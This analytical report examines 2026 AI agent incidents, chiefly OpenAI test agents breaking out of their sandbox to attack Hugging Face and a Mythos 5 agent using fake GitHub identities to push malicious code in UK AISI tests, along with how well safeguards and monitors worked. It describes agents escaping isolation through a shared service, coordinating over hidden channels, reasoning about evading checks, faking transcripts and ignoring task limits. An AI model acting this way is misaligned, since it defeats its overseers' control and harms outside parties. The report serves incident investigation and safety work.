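Rerunning an incident can help show whether a safeguard failed by chance or has a blind spot. Suppose an investigator sends the monitor the request that caused the harm another 100 times. If the monitor misses it 97 times, it has a blind spot for that request, but if it misses it only four times, the original miss was probably chance. The investigator needs the same monitor version and settings that were in use during the incident, which is another reason to record them. Interviews can provide information missing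 from the logs, such as why a reviewer trusted the monitor.

For deeper investigations, METR suggests ablations, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. This is a but-for test on the training data, and it has the same weakness as why-because analysis. If either of two sets of examples is enough to teach the behaviour, removing only one will not change the behaviour.

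Most of METR's questions are about why the agent misbehaved, so the answers would be most informative about its safety training. METR also wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active. But to find out why the classifier or the reviewer missed the behaviour, investigators would have to test those safeguards too.

### Reporting rules, cost and confidentiality

Outside investigators can only examine incidents they hear about. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, identifies gaps in US state and EU reporting rules. The next section describes how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. California officials said this incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other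 developers.

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, more reliable ways to identify which agent took an action, and rules on what data developers must preserve. For attribution, preserving data may matter most, because investigators can interview staff months later but can't recover a deleted log.

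Some organisations publish useful accounts voluntarily. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a test in which agents from the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs probed the live website of the research group Epoch AI for answers that didn't exist. Trajectory's account of its own failures included a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave, the kind of fact a software log wouldn't contain. Neely thinks the two organisations were open partly because each knew the other would publish, and most companies don't have that incentive.

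Time and expense are serious objections to requiring full investigations. METR expects one to take weeks or months, and the NTSB took 20 months to report on the Tempe crash. Retraining a large model for an ablation could be very expensive, and a smaller model may not misbehave in the same way. METR suggests narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner. Companies could also use precursor scores to decide which near misses deserve a full investigation.

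Confidentiality is harder to deal with. Logs may contain users' private conversations or trade secrets, and a detailed account of how a request got past every safeguard could help future attackers. But if a company controls what investigators see and publish, readers have less reason to trust the findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report for METR. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, but the reviewers had only Anthropic's own report to work from. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave METR researchers the same access to internal systems as employees.

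Legal protection can make companies more willing to cooperate. Uber and Volvo were formal parties to the Tempe investigation, and US law bars the use of NTSB reports in civil suits for damages. This protection applies only to civil suits, so it would do little to reassure a driver or a reviewer who might face criminal charges. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours for developers that report early and candidly.

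## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Several of OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, one active safeguard failed, and staff had seen warnings weeks earlier. OpenAI's August technical report gives enough detail to work out the state of each safeguard.

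The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The two models tested were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and its agents drove most of the attack.

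The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. From 8 July they got online and left one another messages. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a group of machines. About 1,200 agents used the message channel and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

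The attack did not improve the agents' scores. They had already worked out how to produce correct flags, but believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do.

### The state of each safeguard

| Safeguard | State | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Production classifiers | Absent | OpenAI left them off to measure the models' full abilities |
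| Production system prompts (standing instructions to the model) | Absent | Agents ran with simpler, generic ones |
| Automatic review of actions | Absent | No second model checked risky actions |
| Monitors that read agents' reasoning | Absent | They covered many training runs, but not these tests |
| The models' own safety training | Weakened, then missed | Most agents on the channel joined the attack |
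| Network isolation | Challenged and missed | Agents reached the internet on 8 July |
| Staff observation, late May | Alarm without adequate action | A team saw unauthorised messages and internet use |
| Security alert, 27 June | Alarm without adequate action | Staff advised that the run need not stop |
| Repair, 5–6 July | Worked in part | Agents were online again by 8 July |
| Security alert, 19 July | Too late | The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier |
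| Hugging Face's detection | Worked after some harm | The company cut off access on 13 July |

Because the four safeguards were absent, the incident provides no evidence about how often they fail. Their absence left only network isolation and the models' own restraint between the agents and the internet.

For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks, as it disclosed in its first statement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). Even so, many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the channel for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them joined in. Only a few agents considered alerting a human, and none tried.

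The agents were copies of two models, and they read the same messages and encouraged one another, so this shouldn't be treated as 533 separate tests of safety training. The 90% figure reflects how these models behaved in this group, and an agent working alone might have shown more restraint. A few agents did refuse to take part.

### Warnings and a partial repair

OpenAI had at least three chances to act before the attack. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message channel and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were leaving messages for one another, but the on-call staff advised against stopping the run. Late on 4 July, after eight days of administrator control over the software service that carried their messages, the agents overloaded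 it and it crashed.

This time OpenAI took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and fixed the flaw that had given them control. It also rebuilt the service, which wiped the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July an agent was back on the internet, and by that evening agents had set up new message channels.

The June responders knew about the message channel, but OpenAI says its existence and significance were "not apparent" to the leaders handling the July incident. So they repaired a hacked service without knowing that agents had been using it to cooperate. OpenAI says such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. It is now writing rules on what behaviour staff must report and to whom, and on who can stop a run.

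OpenAI's judgement of the earlier responses varies. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should" have. Agents in a hacking test are expected to do suspicious things, which is some defence of the June responders. But the responders had found agents on separate tasks exchanging messages, which the test didn't call for, so the decision to let the run continue can be criticised without hindsight about Hugging Face.

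Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI paused some tests a week later, and agents got out again soon after the tests restarted. Cutting the agents off from the service altogether, as OpenAI did on 20 July, would probably have worked better. Whether the June decision was a but-for cause therefore depends on what a proper response would have included.

Sabin (2026) also concludes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

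### Who detected the attack

No OpenAI safeguard identified the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI wrote to it on 17 July as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July, an alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network, where agents were by then attacking OpenAI's systems. Nobody connected the alert with Hugging Face until 20 July, when OpenAI contacted the company about stolen credentials and learnt that it had already replaced two of them.

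Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a combination of security signals exposed the intrusion, and that the company uses a language model to separate real threats from noise in its signals. Hugging Face locked the agents out on Monday 13 July, about two days after they first extracted data from its servers. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its response that weekend was slower than it wanted.

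Hugging Face's response was only part of what ended the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all those that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR thinks something outside the agents killed their runs, but doesn't know what. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face cut off access, so crediting detection with the whole decline would overstate its effect.

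### One service behind several failures

The incident centred on Artifactory, a package manager that OpenAI ran so that agents could install software. It could reach the internet to fetch packages, and agents in separate sandboxes could all reach it. It therefore became both their route to the internet and their channel for messaging each other.

The safeguards meant to keep agents off the internet and apart from each other both depended on one service, Artifactory. In a fault tree, its compromise would be one event under two branches. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet directly, but the agent then got out through Artifactory. The isolation would look sound to an investigator who had only the record of the direct attempt.

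OpenAI closed the flaws it knew about, but the agents found others in the same service, which suggests that the arrangement mattered more than any particular flaw. An analyst who listed each flaw as a separate cause would recommend a series of patches and could miss why any new flaw was so dangerous.

The open channel may also have weakened the models' restraint. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI, reports that OpenAI began training a highly persistent experimental model on 11 June. The model had access to Artifactory and could learn from messages that earlier models had left there. OpenAI confirms that the main model in the attack trained while the channel and the route to the internet were open.

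When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind this model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised messages had stayed fairly flat, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data between agents, had risen sharply. Agents had also increasingly probed the systems around them, and sometimes earned rewards for solving tasks that way.

This is good evidence that training reinforced the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the open channel caused it. OpenAI thinks the messaging began partly because it had trained agents to cooperate through an approved tool, and the agents carried the habit over to other settings. Researchers would have to train a similar model with the channel closed to separate the two explanations. About 5% of the agents in the attack were GPT-5.6 Sol, so an agent didn't need the research model's particular training to join in. But the Sol agents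 joined a channel that the research model's agents had set up.

### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%. Those 198 supplied 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message channel. Comparing the odds gives

(0.93/0.07) ÷ (198/700) = 13.3/0.283 ≈ 47.

Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that some model had solved. Even if they discussed all 198 unsolved tasks, they discussed only about 15 of the other 700.

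Many of the unsolved tasks may be impossible. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. That is more than 22%, perhaps because a model can sometimes get a correct flag in another way. The first message in May also came from an agent whose task was blocked because it needed a file the agent couldn't get.

Some of the 47-fold difference may reflect time spent searching rather than the impossibility of the task itself. An agent that cannot finish keeps working for longer, and agents that did more reasoning were more likely to find the channel. A limit on each run would also reduce the time spent searching.

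Impossible tasks help explain why so many agents tested the safeguards for so long, while Artifactory, the shared service, helps explain why the safeguards failed. Tens of thousands of agents were running, some for days, so even an unlikely escape had many chances to happen. One success was enough, because the agent that succeeded could tell the others. OpenAI now plans to train models to report a broken task or stop safely.

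### Would the missing safeguards have worked?

OpenAI argues that its production safeguards would have detected the agents' behaviour or made it much rarer. If OpenAI is right, much of the solution is to use these existing safeguards in internal tests. The evidence for its claim differs from one safeguard to another.

OpenAI says its production classifiers would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym responses as unsafe, which is probably true. METR also thinks it likely that they would have blocked many of the agents' actions. But the agents had been assigned to hack, so a classifier that blocked all hacking would have stopped the test along with the attack, and OpenAI would have learnt little about the models' full abilities. To stop only the attack, a safeguard would have had to distinguish the assigned hacking from the unassigned hacking, and flagging ExploitGym responses in general doesn't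 show that one could.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often agents try to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold with the production system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). This is the strongest of the claims in one respect, because the agents ran with the production settings and could respond to them.

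This evidence is still thin. The technical report calls the experiments preliminary and says the drop "can" be this large, which may describe the best case. It describes the harness as ChatGPT's in one place and as that of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in another. The main model may not have been tested, since OpenAI shut it down in late July. ExploitGym's instructions had already told agents to use only the intended flaw, and many ignored them, so the effect must depend on more than a clear rule.

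Even a hundredfold drop might not be enough. Suppose 20,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, so about 20 will succeed. If production settings cut that chance to 1 in 100,000, the probability that at least one agent gets out is still 18%. If they cut it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the probability is 86%. The settings would probably also make other agents less willing to follow, which could keep a breakout small, but a measure of average behaviour doesn't show how much.

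In automatic review, a second model examines actions that need special permission before they run, and can block them or ask the user to confirm. OpenAI tried it on recorded runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs or the share of actions flagged.

The protection this offers depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose the reviewer misses 30% of dangerous actions, its misses are independent, and an attack needs five such actions. If the first flag ends the run, an agent completes the attack with probability 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400, so one or two of 700 agents would succeed on average. If a flag only blocks the action and the agent can try again, the agent needs about 17 attempts on average, which it can easily make if it works for days.

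**Reasoning monitors.** OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the recordings show agents writing openly about cheating and about attacking an outside company. METR also found that the agents seemed unconcerned about anyone reading their reasoning.

But the claim is about the monitors OpenAI had in August, after it had expanded the system. OpenAI also says that, for its review, it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, OpenAI tested it on an incident that had helped to shape it. A fairer test would use the July version, or an incident that OpenAI hadn't used to improve the monitors.

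An alert also has to lead to action. The security tool worked on 27 June, but the run continued. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule makes the claim about reasoning monitors much more persuasive.

### Testing a safeguard on recordings

Running a safeguard on recordings of an incident can show that the recordings contain evidence of the incident and that the safeguard responds to it. This is useful because if the reviewer had flagged nothing, OpenAI could have ruled it out as a remedy without further testing.

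Recordings of an attack contain few or no harmless runs, so they cannot be used to measure a monitor's false-alarm rate. A monitor that flagged every run would pass a test based only on these recordings. If a monitor flags 2% of 20,000 harmless runs, staff have 400 false alarms to examine, which takes 200 hours at 30 minutes each. If the monitor also flags one real attack, responders have good reason to expect that alert to be false too. False alarms may be especially common in hacking tests, where permitted behaviour looks much like an attack.

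False alarms hindered the investigation of the incident. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers. OpenAI could estimate how often its own monitors raise false alarms by testing them on thousands of ordinary runs, including ExploitGym runs in which agents stayed within the rules.

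A recording also shows only what an agent did when nobody stopped it. Once a safeguard would have blocked an action, the rest of the recording no longer applies, because the agent might have given up or tried something less obvious. There is some evidence for both. One agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another objected. Others looked for workarounds when Hugging Face's systems rejected them. METR found that agents frequently reasoned about how to evade automated checks, so a safeguard's catch rate may be higher on recordings than against agents that know about it.

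Counting catches action by action can also understate the value of an early catch. Blocking the agent that set up the main message channel on 8 July might have prevented hundreds of later dangerous actions, including some that the reviewer would have missed.

Some of the recordings may be unreliable. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained faked records of the agents' actions. The fakes it found were small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the monitors use a different record from the transcripts that OpenAI gave METR. Faked records matter most for the automatic reviewer, which judges actions, and less for a monitor that also reads the agent's reasoning.

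The reviewer and the reasoning monitor might also miss the same behaviour, as Yang's AI judges often did.

### Competing explanations

OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as an outlier caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. It also accepts that its safeguards didn't cover internal tests well enough and that its response to early warnings was weak.

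Calling this behaviour rare is hard to defend. The test included impossible tasks, OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and agents had been exchanging messages since May. After the July repair wiped the channel, agents rebuilt it within two days of the tests restarting. Because the same conditions were present for weeks and the behaviour returned so quickly, a lasting common cause explains it better than an unlucky coincidence.

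METR and Redwood focus on the agents' motives and cooperation. OpenAI's first statement said that the agents were seeking solutions to the test, but METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. An AI classified the main motive of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It judged that about 60% were seeking information about the scorer and about 30% were seeking solutions or other agents' records. METR didn't check these classifications carefully, and many agents had both motives. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would have left the main motive in place, while telling agents how OpenAI scored them might have removed much of it.

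Critics in computer security put more weight on the design of the test environment. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) calls the incident a classic failure of isolation, because every agent could reach one shared component with network access. Horatau argues that designers of modern sandboxes assume something will eventually get out, so they build further defences to limit the damage.

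OpenAI largely conceded this point in its repairs. It removed Artifactory from the research environment, and its new design puts two separate layers of network isolation around risky work. The agents' skill at finding unknown flaws made the weakness easier to exploit, but that doesn't excuse relying on a single shared service in a test meant to measure that skill.

Horatau's explanation, poor isolation, is the most useful one for deciding what to repair first. But it doesn't explain why so many agents joined an attack they recognised as out of bounds, or why an alert in June led to so little. Better isolation would have contained these agents, but it wouldn't have made them any safer to use where they need internet access.

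### Limits of the outside investigation

The METR and Redwood investigation is independent evidence about the agents, but it doesn't settle whether the missing safeguards would have worked. The agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the origins of the behaviour in training, and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. METR didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication. CrowdStrike, a security company OpenAI hired, helped check what the agents had done on the networks, but that doesn't establish what an absent monitor would have caught.

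Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July, so they could say little about the warnings in May and June. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits for the analysis. It also says it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but that it stands by its conclusions.

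The transcripts were far too long for the three researchers to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Sol made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. METR saw no sign that Sol lied, but wasn't confident it would have caught a lie.

METR couldn't question or rerun the main research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from putting the same agents back in the same situation with one safeguard switched on.

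## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, July 2026

Two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, an AI agent in a British government test tried to get malicious code into a real software project. It invented several online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Unlike METR in the OpenAI case, the researchers who investigated this incident could run the main model again.

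The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was measuring how well AI models can hack. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The institute ran the test 122 times, with seven models and two networks. To see the models' full abilities, it left internet access on and switched off the developers' classifiers. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. The institute found no resulting harm.

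### Who stopped the code

| Safeguard | State | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' classifiers | Absent | UK AISI switched them off |
| Limits on internet access | Absent | UK AISI left the internet open so agents could download tools |
| Instruction to leave outsiders alone | Absent | Staff hadn't thought it necessary |
| Monitoring built for the test | Absent | Nothing watched the agents as they worked |
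| The models' safety training | Challenged and missed | Agents overstepped in 10 runs |
| Sign-up checks at GitHub, where developers share code | Challenged and missed | An agent opened accounts under false identities |
| General security monitoring | Too late | An alert came on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began |
| Outside developer | Worked | Opened some of the agent's code in isolation and warned the maintainers |
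| Project maintainer | Worked | Refused the code |

The sandbox around the agents is harder to classify. UK AISI says no agent tried to break out of it or attack the institute's own systems, so the sandbox was apparently never challenged. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic later examined eight other runs and found that in six the agent had repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password. If that computer was outside the exercise, agents did challenge at least one part of the setup.

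Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the alert didn't end the most serious one. That agent was still pressing the maintainers when it used up its allowance of text, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

The people who stopped the code had no part in the test and hadn't agreed to act as its final safeguard. They also weren't independent of each other, because the maintainers had the developer's warning. Under the method used to score nuclear precursors, this near miss's score would be the probability that the maintainer would have accepted the code, which nobody has measured. Starting from a flat prior, one refusal gives an estimated 1 in 3 chance that a maintainer would accept the code, so it is weak evidence that the next one would refuse too. UK AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human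 vigilance, which is a better reading than the reassurance people often take from near misses.

### Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Anthropic's Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, overstepped in 1 of 35. The other five models never overstepped in their combined 44 runs. Both Mythos 5 and Sol had open internet access and no classifiers, so the runs amount to a natural experiment on the models themselves.

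Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would produce so uneven a split. Take the 78 runs and pick 10 at random to be the ones that overstepped. The probability that exactly nine of them are Mythos 5 runs is

C(43, 9) × C(35, 1) / C(78, 10) = 0.016,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding all the other splits that are no more likely than this one gives p ≈ 0.02.

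The test counts runs rather than actions because the actions within a run are closely connected. Mythos 5 agents took 17 of the 19 actions and Sol took 2, but most of the 17 came from one agent's long campaign. Counting all 17 as separate evidence would greatly overstate the case against Mythos 5.

The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. If three of the nine Mythos 5 runs that went wrong did so only because of such leftovers, excluding those three gives 6 of 40 against 1 of 35, and p rises to 0.11.

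Another problem is that some prompts mistakenly prohibited the intended solution, so the agent had no permitted way to finish. XenoSpectrum reports that ten Mythos 5 runs had such prompts, and that the agent tried the forbidden route in seven of them. (This is a different count from the nine runs that affected outsiders.) If Sol received fewer flawed prompts, the two models' results could differ even if the models behave the same way. Suppose both overstep in 75% of runs with a flawed prompt and 5% of the rest, and only Mythos 5 received flawed prompts. We would then expect about nine bad runs for Mythos 5 and two for Sol, which is close to what happened.

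UK AISI found that some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so flawed prompts can't be the whole explanation. A later experiment by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, provides better evidence. They gave eight models the same 100 hacking scenarios, each with a named target and a record of failed attempts. An AI simulated the networks and the internet. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task and, when it didn't, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

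| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

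Mythos 5 did this nearly nine times as often as Sol, compared with about seven times in the original runs. The two experiments counted different things, so the similarity between the ratios means little. But both models faced the same scenarios in this experiment, so uneven prompts or anything another agent left behind couldn't have caused the gap. That supports the inference that the models' training differs in a way that affects this behavior.

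The last column gives reasons not to read the rates as a ranking of restraint. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both score 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked difficult, so a more capable model with the same training might attempt it. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since the model ran out of room to continue in 153 of its 200 runs.

### Telling the model that the target was real

During the incident, Mythos 5 described the maintainers as characters in the exercise. An obvious explanation is that it made an honest mistake and would have stopped if it had known they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident. When an agent's record grows too long for the model to process, the model writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its code, removed wording that implied the maintainer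 was simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The agent then continued for up to 50 turns on a simulated internet.

Anthropic also ran its own replays, resuming the transcript at various points, in some cases after editing the evidence or the model's earlier reasoning. The table combines both sets of replays and takes Anthropic's figures from Bot Mutiny.

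| Replays by | Resumed | Change | Mythos 5 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early | None | 83% |
| Anthropic | Early | Its own reasoning notes possible harm to real people | 13% |
| Anthropic | Mid-attack or later | None | 98% |
| Anthropic | Mid-attack or later | Transcript shows that the developers are real | 95% |
| UK AISI | Just before submitting code | 16 clarifications | 25 of 25 |
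| UK AISI | Just before submitting code | 16 clarifications and an instruction not to attack | 3 of 25 |

Learning that the target was real made almost no difference once the attack was under way, which is hard to explain as an honest mistake. The early replays are more encouraging, but editing the model's reasoning gave it the conclusion as well as the facts. The drop from 83% to 13% therefore indicates what Mythos 5 does after it recognises the danger, but not how often it would recognise the danger by itself.

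Telling the agent not to attack worked much better than giving it information. When UK AISI added this instruction to the same 16 clarifications, the agent attacked in 3 of 25 replays instead of all 25. The lack of such an instruction in the original test was therefore probably important, but including one would not have been a dependable safeguard. At an attack rate of 12% per run, the chance that at least one of nine agents would attack is 68%, and with only 25 replays the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. UK AISI put the instruction in the agent's notes, and it might carry more weight in the original prompt.

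The effect of an instruction also seems to fade. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, in replays of an earlier attack by Mythos 5, a reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model carries on because it has already started.

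Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the model direct questions at the same points. With about four or more clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope, but the replayed agents continued. Five of the six other models in the main comparison showed a similar gap between answers and actions, although for some it shrank or disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. A company that tests safety training by asking a model what it should do could therefore badly underestimate how often that training fails during a long task.

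The two teams' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies. The teams shared and discussed their findings, and both used Claude models to simulate the internet and classify the results. An error in how Claude judges such transcripts could affect both teams' results. METR is due to review the transcripts separately.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic had already found four incidents in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. Each prompt stated that the agent had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. The same outside company had built all four tests, so the incidents are closer to one failure of network isolation than to four. They provide more evidence about safety training, because they cover seven runs by four different models.

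When Anthropic disclosed the first three on 30 July, it described them as closer to operational failures and said that Claude seemed to have believed its targets were part of a simulation. This explanation mistakenly treats one failure as ruling out another. The open connection explained how the agents reached real systems, but the models' restraint also had to fail for the agents to attack those systems. In September, Anthropic withdrew the claim about what Claude believed and concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards carrying on.

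The best evidence for the change of view concerns Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from that run separately, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real about 1% of the time. UK AISI found a similar pattern in its own incident. Models often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated but never clearly bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was real, whereas ordinary carelessness should produce some errors in both directions.

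The other two models that Anthropic studied closely failed differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was a permitted target because it shared a name with the fictional one. In replays, hints that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed. An internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name, which would count as a success for its safety training, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions 43% of the time. If the chances weren't independent, it might have gone on indefinitely. When its instructions offered a way to report a broken test without penalty, the same model gave up the task every time, within four turns of losing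 its assigned target.

### A monitor that believed the model

Anthropic tested its current safeguards on recordings of the three main incidents. The classifiers on Fable 5, its generally available model, would have blocked all three. A separate check for dangerous actions by coding agents would have blocked two. New monitors that read the model's reasoning after the fact would have caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor judged from the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

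Biased reasoning is therefore a shared cause of failure. In the same run, it weakened the model's own restraint and would have made the monitor meant to detect that failure ineffective. A safeguard that judges actions or network traffic is less vulnerable because it depends less on the model's account of what it is doing.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that people have lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents broke out of containment, Anthropic's environment was accidentally connected to the internet, and UK AISI deliberately left internet access open. Martin told Scientific American that the common factor was that nobody was monitoring them. That is broadly fair, though UK AISI's general security monitoring did eventually raise the alarm. The type of monitoring also matters. Reading the models' reasoning afterwards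 would have missed the worst of Anthropic's incidents, while Anthropic says its new live monitors, which can block an action before it runs, reliably catch such behaviour.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, state the task's limits in the prompt, confirm that the task is solvable, and monitor runs live.

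### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The search used an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. They included the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

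The search never looked at the fourth incident, so making it better at recognising attacks would not have helped.

The second search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

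Finding all four is reassuring, but four incidents is a small test. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four 1 time in 16. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, so they may have been easier to find than an unfamiliar case. Claude saw only what the first stage flagged, so both stages would have missed an incident that left no obvious trace of internet access.

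Many of these agents had no real opportunity to do harm, so four in 481 million is not a failure rate either. UK AISI has also been searching its own records. It had scanned around 40,000 past transcripts when iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported on the incident.

### Why newer Claude models behave better

Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not identify a single root cause. It found examples of such reasoning in training runs, but they didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks weren't directly rewarding it. This is some evidence against UK AISI's hypothesis that training may favour models whose conclusions let them finish the task. The institute accepts that its evidence for the hypothesis is indirect, since it can't see how Anthropic trains its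 models.

Faulty training tasks may still have contributed. In August, Anthropic described deliberately training a model on 80 tasks that it could cheat on. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own rewards to a greater degree than the company's released models did. Enough cheating in training can therefore produce this sort of behaviour, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did so in Mythos 5. Anthropic also admits that its human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms, so some of those tasks stayed in use too long.

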